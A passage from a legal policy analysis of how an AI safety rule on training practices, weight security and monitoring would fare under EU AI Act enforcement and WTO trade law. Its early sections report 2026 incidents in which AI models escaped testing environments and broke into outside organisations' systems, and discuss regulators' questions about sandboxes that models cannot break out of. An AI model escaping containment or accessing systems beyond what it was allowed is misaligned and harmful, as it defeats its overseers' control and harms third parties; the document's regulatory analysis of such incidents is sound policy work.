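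Drafters can avoid this problem in the example rule fairly easily by describing the required conduct in the binding text and stating there that the rule applies wherever the developer trained the model. The text should also give a better reason for the rule than a level playing field, since a government that aims to deny foreign rivals a competitive advantage will have more trouble at the WTO than one that aims to protect its people.

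Quintais prefers what he calls voluntary extraterritoriality. Under the first draft of the Code of Practice, from November 2024, developers would have agreed to offer in the EU only models that had complied with EU copyright law throughout their development. Such a promise avoids the legal dispute, but a company can refuse to make it.

### Powers and inquiries since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

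The AI Office can now demand information, get access to a model, run its own evaluations and require a provider to reduce risks. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that it can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission can fine a company simply for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. This may be the Commission's most useful power for dealing with conduct abroad, because a company that wants to keep its European customers risks a fine if it doesn't answer. The Commission had less leverage before August. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in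 June.

The first serious test came from two incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

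The Commission had already sent a first round of requests to more than 30 providers, asking how they protect their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor their models' use. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The example rule would require something close to this, and the Commission is putting these questions to companies around the world.

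The inquiries have not yet produced a decision. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not formally accused either company of anything. US threats of tariffs over EU digital rules may give it another reason for caution.

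### Does the research exemption cover testing?

The delay may also reflect doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Some lawyers think it does not.

The Act's text supports their argument well. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Both summer incidents happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market. Such concepts fit badly when a model that nobody has yet sold gets into another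 company's systems.

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. But the Act seems to be written for planned trials, and it is unclear whether an accidental escape from a simulated environment would count as such testing.

The Commission would be judging the provider's precautions, which Article 55 covers, rather than the experiment. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission has also said publicly that the duties run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. It has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. That position makes sense only if the duty to report can cover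 events during a test.

This answer is incomplete, because the Article 55 duties apply to providers that place models on the EU market, and a model under test may not be on it yet. One way to reconcile the provisions is to read the exemption as protecting work on a model only while the model stays in the laboratory. Once the developer offers the model in the EU, the Commission can look back at how the developer tested and secured it. Pistillo similarly separates the question of whether the Act covers a model that a company keeps for its own use from the question of what the provider of a covered model owed before release.

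This reading gives effect to both the exemption and the lifecycle duties. The duty to reduce risks from the start of pre-training would mean very little if the exemption permanently protected everything before release, and lawmakers would have had no reason to write an exemption that protected nothing. The Commission could therefore penalise careless testing of a model that later went on sale, but could not intervene in an experiment on one that had not.

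The Commission might have a second argument. In its guidelines, it treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If an agent that escaped was a new version of a model already on sale in the EU, the test took place after the model reached the market, and the exemption would not apply. The companies know which pre-training runs their test versions came from, and the Commission can require them to disclose this.

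### Models never offered in the EU

On any of these readings, the Act applies only where there is some connection with the EU, and a developer can avoid one by keeping its best model for its own use, temporarily or permanently. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and Pistillo points out that a company may never release some of its models.

The Commission has tried to narrow the gap. Its guidelines count a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A company that sells a chatbot in Europe might therefore have duties for an unreleased model that helps run it. Pistillo suggests that the Act could also apply when a company makes an internal system available to staff in its European offices, unless it developed and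 uses the system solely for scientific research, but he regards the Act's scope here as an open question.

None of this would apply to a laboratory that keeps its model and staff outside the EU and sells nothing there, even though its agents could still break into a European company's computers during a test. Removing a model from sale might not help either. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can respond to a market restriction by saying that it has shut down the model and is using another.

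The example rule has the same limit, but a developer's home government can regulate internal use. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

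## Finding which trade obligations the rule would breach

Before the importing country adopts the example rule, its lawyers need to know which duties another government could accuse it of breaching. WTO law has one set of duties for goods and another for services, and negotiators wrote both before anyone sold access to an AI model. The lawyers must therefore first classify the four test cases as trade in goods or services.

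### Is a model a good, a service or neither?

A foreign model that users access online is the easiest to classify. The user receives only the model's answers, not the model, so the supplier is providing a service. The GATS applies to any government measure that affects trade in services, whatever technology the supplier uses.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (2021), the law professor Anupam Chander addresses two objections to this view. The first is that governments made their GATS commitments without mentioning AI and should not be bound by promises they never intended to make. China made a similar argument about the electronic distribution of audiovisual recordings, and the Appellate Body rejected it. A commitment that describes a service in general terms can cover technologies that did not exist when the country made it.

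The other objection is that AI is only a method of doing something, and trade law should be based on what the customer gets. People have made the same argument about production methods for goods such as tuna. Chander replies that governments have always regulated how people provide services, because the quality of a service is hard to inspect. They license engineers and expect accountants to follow standard procedures. A rule about how a developer trained its model is therefore less unusual for a service than for a good.

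An imported car is a good, and an AI model stored in it is part of the car, like the software that controls the brakes. But if its voice assistant sends the driver's words to a data centre abroad, the company processing them is also supplying a service. In a 1990s dispute over bananas, WTO tribunals accepted that one measure can fall under both of the WTO's agreements on goods and services.

The open-weight model is much harder to classify. If the developer mailed it on a hard drive, it would arrive as a good, but WTO members have never agreed on how to classify a download. They have discussed electronic transmissions since 1998, and *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) reports that the question remains open. A download resembles a good because the user keeps a copy and can run it without the developer's help. But customs schedules mostly describe physical things. Indonesia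 is the only member known to have created a tariff line for software sent electronically, and it charges no duty on it. The EU has long held that electronic transmissions can include services, to which customs duties do not apply.

A free download might also be neither a good nor a service. The developer may have no contract with the user beyond a standard licence, and may never know that the user exists, which looks more like publishing than trade. Some agreements outside the WTO avoid the problem. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), for instance, forbids discrimination against "digital products", including computer programs that can be sent electronically, without classifying them as goods or services. But its definition covers products made for commercial sale or distribution, so a free model might still fall outside it.

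Relying on this gap would be unwise, because a tribunal that had to decide would probably place the download under one agreement or the other. An official can prepare by checking the rule against both.

The domestic developer needs no classification, since it matters only as the benchmark against which a tribunal would judge the treatment of foreign suppliers.

### What countries have promised on services

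Most-favoured-nation treatment applies to nearly all services, whether or not a country has listed them. If the importing country accepted weak evidence from American developers and refused the same evidence from Chinese ones, it could breach this duty even if it had promised nothing about AI.

Market access and national treatment, by contrast, bind a country only in the sectors listed in its schedule of commitments, and only to the extent the schedule specifies. National treatment for services is similar to national treatment for goods. The market access obligation forbids six kinds of restriction, four of which are limits on quantity, such as a cap on the number of suppliers.

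Each schedule has separate entries for different ways of supplying a service. The most important here is cross-border supply (mode 1), in which a supplier in one country serves a customer in another. The entries are easy to misread because "None" means the country keeps no restrictions, and so has promised full access, while "Unbound" means it has promised nothing.

Chander and a colleague found at least 77 countries with commitments on data processing, though some of these commitments may not cover the whole category. Most schedules of commitments rely on a 1991 United Nations list of services, which has entries for data processing and databases but none for AI. A service can belong to only one category, normally the one that describes it most specifically. A combination of services is classified by the part that gives it its essential character.

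These rules suit a model built for one task better than they suit a general-purpose model, which may draft a contract, explain a rash and write software for the same user. No specific category covers all of these tasks, so data processing seems the best fit for general access to a model. Soprana (2022), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that AI-specific measures affecting trade in services fall under the GATS, but sees the classification of AI-powered services as one of the reasons the agreement's limits are uncertain.

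### US–Gambling: a ban as a quota of zero

The leading case on market access concerned online betting. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state, licensed companies that took bets from Americans over the internet. Three US federal laws (the Wire Act, the Travel Act and the Illegal Gambling Business Act) prohibited this, and in 2003 Antigua complained to the WTO.

In April 2005, the WTO Appellate Body held that the United States had committed to open its gambling market, though the United States said it had never meant to. Its schedule of commitments listed "other recreational services (except sporting)", which the Appellate Body held included gambling. The schedule's entry for limits on cross-border supply was "None", which meant full access. A country that listed data processing in 1994 may likewise have committed to open its market to AI services without meaning to.

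The WTO Appellate Body held that a ban is one of the forbidden restrictions. The treaty prohibits limits on the number of suppliers "in the form of numerical quotas", and the United States argued that its laws contained no numbers. The Appellate Body rejected this argument because zero is a quantity. It also relied on guidelines from 1993, in which negotiators gave a nationality requirement as an example of a forbidden limit and called it equivalent to a zero quota. The panel had added that, on the American reading, a law stating that "all foreign services are prohibited" would escape the prohibition because it mentioned no number. A country that wants to keep a total ban can leave the sector out of its schedule.

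Under the ruling, a ban on a single means of delivery, such as the internet, is enough for a breach. The ban does not have to discriminate, because the market access obligation forbids quotas even when they apply equally to domestic suppliers.

The United States then relied on the general exceptions, with more success. The WTO Appellate Body accepted that the three laws were necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order, and rejected the panel's view that the United States should have consulted Antigua first. But another statute, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. The United States had not shown that its bans applied to domestic and foreign companies alike in that market, so its defence failed the test in the chapeau.

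The United States did not bring its laws into line. In 2007 an arbitrator allowed Antigua to retaliate by suspending protection for American intellectual property worth up to $21 million a year, far less than the $3.4 billion Antigua requested. The United States also moved to withdraw its commitment on gambling, which the GATS permits if a country negotiates compensation with the members affected. An importing country that wants to withdraw its commitment on data processing could do the same, though the compensation for the AI market might be large.

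### Is a safety condition a quota?

Unlike the American ban, the example rule lets any developer that supplies the required proof enter the market. The importing country would argue that it has set a condition on quality without limiting the number of suppliers. The GATS covers licensing requirements and technical standards separately, in Article VI, which is generally more permissive.

A complainant would answer that a refused developer cannot serve anyone, just as Antigua's casinos could not. It could also cite the panel's finding in US–Gambling that a country promising full access to a sector must allow every service in it. The United States did not properly contest this finding on appeal. On that view, admitting certified models would not justify excluding uncertified ones.

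The importing country seems to have the better argument, because governments could hardly license services at all if every failed licence application counted as a zero quota. But the argument holds only if foreign developers have a real chance of passing. If officials accepted evidence only from a domestic testing laboratory that refused foreign clients, the condition would be close to a ban.

Under Article VI, a complainant can also challenge a licensing requirement or technical standard that undermines a commitment in a listed sector if the measure is, for example, more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service, and if nobody could reasonably have expected it when the country made the commitment. No one in 1994 expected rules about training runs. The example rule's requirement on the security of a developer's servers looks particularly open to challenge, because server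 security has little to do with the quality of the answers that customers receive.

### Chander's two hypothetical cases

Chander applies the GATS to two hypothetical bans. In one, a country prohibits unlicensed medical diagnosis and has no procedure for licensing an AI, so all diagnosis by AI is banned. A foreign company offers an app that judges whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The country has made commitments on data processing but none on medical services. Can the company's government rely on the data-processing commitments to challenge the ban?

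In Chander's view, a country that has made no commitments on medical services probably has no commitment that covers a diagnosis app. "Diagnosis" describes the app more specifically than "data processing" does, so the app is a medical service. If the country had listed medical diagnosis, that commitment would also cover the data processing that goes into a diagnosis, and the country could not require a foreign medical company to use domestic AI.

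In the other case, a country forbids insurers to decide claims automatically. Its domestic insurers still use people to decide claims, while foreign competitors rely on AI, so the ban mainly affects foreign insurers. The country has promised market access and national treatment to foreign insurers that set up an office there. Chander thinks the ban might count as a zero quota. It might also breach national treatment, if insurance decided by AI is "like" insurance decided by people. The country would defend the ban on grounds such as privacy, public order or human dignity, and the complainant would point to a milder alternative, such as Germany's rule, which allows automated insurance decisions but requires insurers to offer human review of refusals.

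The insurance case is closer to the example rule, since both restrict a method of production. The argument that there is a zero quota looks weaker in the insurance case than in US–Gambling, because a foreign insurer can stay in the market by hiring people to decide claims. A developer refused under the example rule is worse off, because it cannot test a model during a training run that has already finished and might have to train a new one.

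Chander concludes that WTO law leaves governments room to insist on what he calls "locally responsible" AI, though it is unclear whether a particular burden would be justified. He thinks internationally agreed frameworks could help. He also considers it legitimate to examine foreign models closely, because their developers may not have trained them for local conditions. For example, kangaroos at first confused Volvo's system for detecting large animals. This reasoning supports testing how a model performs in the importing country, but it gives much less support to rules about who can access the weights in a laboratory abroad.

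### When a rule on goods is a technical regulation

For the car, the lawyers must also consider the TBT Agreement, which covers only goods. Its main duties apply to technical regulations, which Annex 1.1 defines as mandatory documents that lay down "product characteristics or their related processes and production methods". The definition's second sentence adds labelling and similar requirements "as they apply to a product, process or production method".

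The word "related" appears only in the first sentence. Many lawyers infer that a mandatory rule on production methods counts as a technical regulation only if the method has some connection to the product's characteristics, whereas a labelling rule can concern any method. In its 2014 ruling on the EU's ban on seal products, the Appellate Body declined to decide how close that connection must be. Panels have since treated EU limits on palm-oil biofuel as technical regulations.

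Under this definition, a requirement for data filtering or safety training would qualify fairly easily, since both methods are product-related. Requirements to store the weights securely or monitor internal use probably would not. Testing for dangerous capabilities falls in between. It might instead count as a conformity assessment procedure, the agreement's term for checking whether a product meets a requirement, and such procedures carry similar duties. A tribunal would look at the rule as a whole, so one part could bring the rest under the agreement.

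If the example rule is a technical regulation, it must not discriminate, and it must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. The importing country must also use relevant international standards as a basis for the rule, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate. If a draft departs from those standards and may significantly affect trade, the country must notify other members. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) reports that governments already notify AI rules to the TBT Committee. By 2024 a joint committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, had published 31 AI standards. One of them, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how organisations should manage AI development, and outside bodies can certify organisations against it.

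A technical regulation that follows an international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. An official could therefore make the rule easier to defend by accepting certificates under such a standard wherever it covers the conduct in question. But a general management standard probably would not satisfy a government worried that a particular model could help make weapons.

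If the rule is not a technical regulation, the GATT still applies to the car. The example rule forbids anyone, domestic or foreign, to offer an unproven model to users, so it looks like an internal regulation under Article III. If customs officers stopped cars at the port, a complainant would probably also argue that the rule is an import ban under Article XI. The complainant could cite the old tuna panels' view that rules on production methods do not regulate the product. That view has lost much of its authority, but the Appellate Body never formally overruled it.

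### Are two differently trained models "like products"?

National treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment protect only like products or services. The usual test for goods comes from a 1970 GATT working party. A tribunal compares the products' physical properties, end uses and tariff classification, along with consumers' tastes and habits, to help it judge how closely the products compete.

The most important application was EC–Asbestos, decided in 2001. France had banned asbestos, and Canada, a major exporter, argued that the ban protected French makers of substitute fibres. The panel agreed that asbestos and the substitutes were like products, because manufacturers could use either in cement. It refused to consider that asbestos causes cancer, reasoning that health belonged under the exceptions.

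The Appellate Body reversed this. It held that the ability of asbestos fibres to cause cancer is a highly significant physical property. The health risk also affects demand, because the manufacturers who buy the fibres have to consider that customers may stop buying a dangerous product and that they may be sued. When products differ this much physically, the complainant has a heavy burden to show that they still compete. Canada had offered no evidence on consumers' tastes and did not meet that burden. France therefore did not need an exception to justify treating the two fibres differently, though the Appellate Body agreed that one would have applied.

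Suppose two models have equal abilities and prices, but only one developer took the precautions that the example rule requires. The models have the same end uses. For the car, the tariff classification is also the same, and online services have no tariff classification. The remaining criteria are physical properties and consumers' tastes.

If a test shows that one model will help a user make a biological weapon and the other will not, the comparison with asbestos is quite good. But the example rule excludes a model because it has not been tested. Scientists knew that asbestos was dangerous, whereas an untested model may be safe. The importing country would not know whether the model had the dangerous property, so it would have a weaker basis for calling the products different. Poor security is a weaker basis still, because it is not a property of the model that customers use.

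Consumers' tastes could help more. A bank might refuse to build on a model whose developer had been careless, because it fears lawsuits or the model's sudden withdrawal from the market. Evidence of such behaviour, such as contracts or purchasing policies, would support the argument that the models compete less closely. But, as with labels, buyers have little reason to pay extra for precautions that mainly protect others. Polls showing that the public worries about AI would not be enough if the same people kept using the cheapest model.

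A tribunal would probably find the two models like products, at least if they differed only in security and monitoring. There is less case law on services. The United States argued in US–Gambling that online casinos are unlike physical ones because software generates the results, but the panel did not decide this. In a 2016 dispute over Argentina's treatment of suppliers from countries that did not share tax information, the Appellate Body said that likeness depends on competition for services as it does for goods. The panel in that case had not analysed competition properly, so the Appellate Body reversed its finding that the suppliers were like.

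### When different treatment becomes worse treatment

The Appellate Body pointed out in EC–Asbestos that a country may distinguish between products even if they are found to be like, provided that imports as a group fare no worse than like domestic products as a group. An importing country can therefore refuse a careless foreign developer if it also refuses careless domestic ones and the rule does not put foreign developers in general at a competitive disadvantage.

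The threshold of 10^26 operations may be the example rule's greatest weakness here. Many countries have no domestic developer training models that large, so the whole burden would fall on foreign companies, while smaller domestic models that compete with theirs would be exempt. Chander warns that size thresholds can be used to disadvantage foreign firms. The importing country would say that larger models are more dangerous, but the GATT and the GATS would mostly require it to make that argument under their exceptions. Under the TBT Agreement, it could use the argument to deny that there was a breach at all, as the long dispute over the dolphin-safe label showed.

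### US–Tuna II: matching the rule to the risk

In 2008 Mexico challenged the American dolphin-safe label, which had survived a challenge in 1991. Mexico's fleet still caught tuna by encircling dolphins in the eastern tropical Pacific, though now under an international programme with observers on board, and far fewer dolphins died. American law denied the label to all tuna caught this way and required more proof from large purse-seine vessels in that region than from vessels elsewhere.

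The United States argued that its dolphin-safe label was voluntary, but the law prohibited any dolphin-safe claim on tuna that did not meet the label's conditions. The panel and the Appellate Body held that this made the scheme a technical regulation. The label also had commercial value, so losing it put Mexican tuna at a disadvantage. An official label for safely trained AI models could therefore face the same scrutiny as a ban if the law stopped other developers from describing their models as safe.

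Under Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement, such a disadvantage is lawful if it stems exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction, which requires the rule to be even-handed. In 2012 the Appellate Body found that the American rule was not even-handed, because it dealt thoroughly with the danger to dolphins in the eastern tropical Pacific but not with the danger from other fishing methods in other oceans. Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposed the ruling, objects in *Background on the Epic WTO Tuna Dolphin Fight* that the eastern tropical Pacific is the only region where dolphins are known to gather above schools of tuna. If so, extra conditions there would reflect a real difference in danger.

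The United States responded in 2013 by asking for more documents from vessels elsewhere, and lost again in 2015. This time the Appellate Body specified that differences in the labelling conditions had to be "calibrated" to differences in the risk to dolphins across fishing methods and parts of the ocean. *Risk and Regulatory Calibration*, a study of that decision, notes that Article 2.1 does not mention risk. The Appellate Body had developed the test from the requirement of even-handedness.

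In 2016 the United States further tightened the rules for other fisheries, requiring training for captains and stricter tracking of tuna from the net to the can, but it still refused to label tuna caught by encircling dolphins. In April 2017 an arbitrator allowed Mexico to retaliate by about $163 million a year on the basis of the old rules. Six months later, two panels found that the stricter rules for other fisheries had brought the United States into compliance. The Appellate Body agreed in December 2018, ten years after Mexico first complained.

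The victory depended on data about the harm to dolphins each time a crew set its nets. From these data, the panels found encirclement significantly more dangerous than other methods. Mexico wanted them to consider total deaths and the effect on dolphin populations as well. The Appellate Body accepted the per-set measure because the risk in question was to individual dolphins. Mexico also argued that fishing is riskier in waters with less reliable regulation, but did not substantiate this.

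An AI regulator has no comparable figure, because nobody can yet state the expected harm per training run, with and without a given precaution. The importing country could support its threshold with evidence that larger models more often have dangerous capabilities, and could lower or waive it for particular types of model as the evidence changed. It should be especially careful about exemptions, because if a small model performed as well as a large one on tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, and only the large one faced the rule, the threshold would resemble the gap in the American label. A country that wanted to treat developers as riskier merely because their home government regulates lightly would need evidence for that too.

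The dispute also matters to any club of countries that certifies AI. Mexico argued that the United States should have followed the international programme's definition of "dolphin-safe" because it was an international standard. The Appellate Body disagreed because the 14-member agreement behind the definition admitted new countries only by invitation, so it was not open to every WTO member. A certificate designed by a closed group of democracies would have the same problem. Opening the group to every WTO member might give the certificate much more legal weight.

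### Clauses that protect source code

Some trade agreements outside the WTO restrict what evidence a government can demand. The USMCA, in force since 2020, prohibits a member from requiring access to the source code of software owned by another member's companies or citizens as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using that software. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in that code and products containing the software, so it could protect the car as well. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific agreement, has a similar clause, but its original text protects only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure.

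Source code is the text that programmers write, including the programs that train a model, test it or monitor its use. An importing country that demanded this code from every applicant would probably breach the clause. Training produces a model's weights, so they are not source code in the ordinary sense, though a developer might argue that the clause protects them as part of an algorithm.

The USMCA makes an exception for regulators and courts, which may require a company to hand over source code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action if they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. It is unclear whether a routine review of each new model would count as a specific examination. It is safer to accept test reports, security audits and logs in ordinary cases, and ask for code only when officials have a particular reason to doubt that evidence. Companies can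 prove most of what the example rule requires without handing over code.

These clauses bind only the members of each agreement, and the WTO has no general equivalent. Negotiators left source code out of the new agreement on electronic commerce because consensus was hard to reach, as da Fonseca Azevedo notes. In 2023, the American government had withdrawn its support for such rules in those talks, partly to leave more room to regulate technology companies.

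### Could the importer impose a charge instead?

Until recently, an importing country that preferred a charge to a ban would also have faced the WTO moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions. Members agreed to the moratorium in 1998 and renewed it at most of their ministerial conferences. At the March 2026 conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the United States wanted to extend it to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Türkiye would accept only two years, and it expired.

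It also lapsed after the failed conferences of 1999 and 2003, but members later revived it and may do so again. Türkiye said in May 2026 that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but the WTO's General Council met in early October without reaching a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

Meanwhile, 67 members plan to apply the agreement on electronic commerce among themselves, including its permanent ban on such duties, and 23 members made a separate pledge not to charge them, which took effect on 8 May. The 67 want the WTO to recognise their agreement formally, but other members are blocking this. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that the United States has even objected to the WTO's director-general acting as the agreement's depositary, the official who keeps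 the treaty documents.

The expiry gives the importing country only limited new freedom. Jose explains that the moratorium was a political commitment that members could not enforce through WTO dispute settlement. It also concerned customs duties, whereas a charge on every unproven model, domestic or foreign, would be an internal tax, which the country could have imposed before March 2026. A charge on foreign models alone would still breach national treatment if the country had made an unrestricted commitment in the sector.

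Jose warns that the 23-member pledge and some recent bilateral arrangements with the United States may lack the exceptions usually found in trade agreements. A country bound by a commitment without those exceptions might be unable to justify a duty on unsafe models, even if it had good reasons for imposing one.

### Likely breaches in the four test cases

The table assumes that the importing country applies the example rule as written and has not yet relied on any exception.

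| Test case | Likely classification | Likely breaches | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign model reached online | Service | National treatment, if the country has listed computer services and exempt domestic models compete with the foreign one. Market access is possible but less likely. | The wording of the schedule, and whether foreign developers can realistically supply the proof |
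| Foreign open-weight model | Unsettled | The same service duties, or GATT national treatment if a tribunal treats the download as a good. Possibly none at the WTO. | Clauses on digital products in other trade agreements |
| Imported car containing a foreign model | Good, and also a service if the car relies on a remote model | GATT national treatment. If the rule is a technical regulation, also the TBT duties on discrimination and unnecessary restriction. | Evidence that the threshold matches the risk, and demands for source code |
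| Domestic developer | No international trade | None directly. Accepting weaker proof from this developer would strengthen a national treatment claim in the other three cases. | Whether officials apply the same standard of proof to everyone |

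## Justifying the rule by a public aim

If the example rule breaches a trade obligation, the importing country can defend it under the general exceptions in GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV. For the aims that best fit a rule about AI, the country must show that the rule is "necessary". Tribunals read the two articles in much the same way, so whether a model is a good or a service matters less at this stage.

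### Which aims could cover AI safety

The most obvious aim to cite is protecting human life and health, which both agreements list. This aim fits the fear that a model will help someone make a biological weapon or shut down a hospital's computers. A rule responding to the incidents of 2026 is harder to justify this way, because breaking into a company's servers or sending the police a false tip does not clearly threaten anyone's life.

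Both agreements also list public morals. The GATS adds public order, which a footnote limits to genuine and sufficiently serious threats to a fundamental interest of society. An attack on a power grid would probably qualify. GATT Article XX has no public order exception, so the importing country could invoke public order for a model reached online but not for the car.

Another exception covers measures that secure compliance with other laws, and the GATS version expressly includes laws on safety. The other law must be consistent with the agreement, so the example rule cannot serve as its own justification. The country would need a separate law, perhaps one against computer break-ins, and would have to explain how refusing models helps enforce it. In a 2006 dispute over Mexican taxes on soft drinks, the Appellate Body held that a government cannot use the GATT version to enforce another country's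 international obligations. A club of countries would therefore have trouble using it against a government that broke an AI treaty.

Article XX(e), on the products of prison labour, is the only exception expressly about how goods are made. A shirt sewn by a prisoner may be identical to any other shirt. The 1994 tuna panel cited this exception as a sign that the exceptions can cover events abroad, but it does not directly help an AI regulator. The exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources, which the United States used to protect sea turtles, would appeal to a regulator because a measure need only "relate to" conservation. But it hardly fits AI safety, and the GATS has no equivalent.

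That leaves life and health, public morals and, for services, public order. All of them require necessity.

### How tribunals decide what is necessary

The Appellate Body has said that "necessary" is much closer in meaning to "indispensable" than to "making a contribution to" an aim. To decide whether a measure is necessary, a tribunal weighs the importance of the aim and the measure's contribution to it against the restriction on trade. It then usually compares the measure with possible alternatives.

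The government defending the measure must prove that it is necessary, but the complainant must name the alternatives. An alternative counts only if it restricts trade less and still achieves the level of protection the government has chosen, which the tribunal cannot lower. The government can also defeat an alternative by showing that it is merely theoretical, prohibitively expensive or too technically difficult.

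*Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* is the most useful case on what counts as a contribution. A retreaded tyre is a worn tyre with a new tread, and it wears out sooner than a new tyre. Waste tyres can catch fire, and disease-carrying mosquitoes can breed in them. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres to reduce this waste. The European Communities objected that nobody had measured how many waste tyres the ban would prevent.

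In December 2007 the WTO Appellate Body held that a panel could find that Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres would reduce waste without estimating by how much. The panel had reasoned that Brazilians would replace the imports either with new tyres, which last longer, or with domestic tyres retreaded in Brazil, which would otherwise have become waste. Either choice would reduce waste. The panel had then checked the assumptions behind this reasoning, including whether used tyres in Brazil were good enough to retread and whether local firms had the capacity. The Appellate Body did remark that estimates of the reduction would have been very useful.

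The Appellate Body also recognised that some measures, such as those against climate change, take years to show results. In such cases, a government can rely on projections, or on hypotheses that are "tested and supported by sufficient evidence". But the contribution has to be material if the measure restricts trade as severely as an import ban. Brazil had argued that, because it wanted to reduce the risk as far as possible, even a marginal contribution would be enough, but the Appellate Body disagreed.

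Some of the alternatives failed because Brazil was already using them, and the Appellate Body treated them as complements to the ban within a single strategy. One was a scheme that made manufacturers and importers dispose of five waste tyres for every four new ones. Other alternatives, such as landfilling and burning, failed because they dealt with tyres only after they had become waste, and either carried risks of their own or could handle too few tyres. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary, but Brazil still lost the case under the chapeau.

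### Dangers that a finished model reveals

An importing country may fear that a model will help users make a biological weapon. The complainant will argue that the country should test the model before release, much as Amodei proposed for the United States, and admit it if it passes. Testing before release would restrict trade less than the example rule, because a developer that skipped a test during training would not have to train a new model.

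The importing country could reply that testing the finished model gives less protection. Testers with limited time may miss an ability that users later draw out with better prompts or further training. Records from the training run would show testers where to look. The country could also argue that it lacks the staff to test every model, but this argument is weaker because the country could let developers pay an approved laboratory to do the work.

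The complainant seems to have the better case unless there is evidence that tests during training catch dangers that later tests miss. The importing country could avoid the problem by accepting thorough tests after training instead. Its users would lose little protection, but it would give up the chance to learn about a dangerous model while the developer was already using it internally.

### Dangers that arise in the laboratory

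Testing the finished model does not address poor security or unmonitored internal use, so the complainant cannot rely on the most obvious alternative to the rule. But the importing country has a harder time showing that its rule contributes to its aim, because the rule reduces these dangers only if it leads developers to change their practices. If a developer gives up the market and carries on as before, criminals can still steal the weights, and an escaped agent can still attack computers in the importing country.

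The 1994 tuna panel thought that a measure could not be "necessary" if it worked only by forcing other governments to change their policies. In *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres*, by contrast, the Appellate Body counted the overall scheme's likely effect on the behaviour of retreaders and other businesses over time in Brazil's favour. But those retreaders were in Brazil, whereas a foreign AI developer can leave the market instead of changing its practices.

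The size of that market may therefore matter legally. The EU could plausibly argue that developers will improve their security to keep their European customers, but a country that provides one percent of a developer's revenue could not make that argument with much confidence. So the same rule could be necessary in a large country and unnecessary in a small one. A small country might point to similar rules elsewhere and argue that together they change developers' behaviour. The Appellate Body looked at the combined effect of Brazil's own measures, but it is unclear whether a tribunal would extend this reasoning to measures in several countries.

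Once a developer has published a model's weights, no one needs to steal them, so requiring the developer to prove that it secured them makes sense only for the period before publication. If the importing country read the requirement as a duty to keep the weights secret permanently, it would be banning open-weight models and would have to justify that ban as a separate policy.

The complainant could propose something like the EU's AI Act, which relies on inquiries and fines instead of approval before release. This alternative is serious because it already exists. Based on the Brazilian case, the importing country could reply that requiring proof before release prevents harm, whereas inquiries and fines mostly respond to it. It could also reply that inquiries and fines complement the example rule, an argument that is more convincing if the country already uses them on its own developers. A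 smaller country could add that it has no practical way to collect a fine from a company with no assets within its borders.

The complainant might also suggest negotiating with the developer's home government first, but the Appellate Body rejected a similar argument in US–Gambling.

### Uncertain and disputed science

The importing country would be asking a tribunal to accept its rule even though experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. The case law is fairly favorable to the country on this point. In EC–Asbestos, the Appellate Body said that a government may act in good faith on a respected minority view among scientists, and that it does not have to quantify a health risk.

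Uncertainty can also count against an alternative. The European Communities had suggested that Brazil put waste tyres in controlled landfills. The panel rejected the proposal because the evidence did not clearly distinguish controlled landfills from uncontrolled ones, so it could not conclude that the controlled ones were safer. An importing country could similarly argue that nobody has shown tests of finished models to be reliable enough to replace the example rule.

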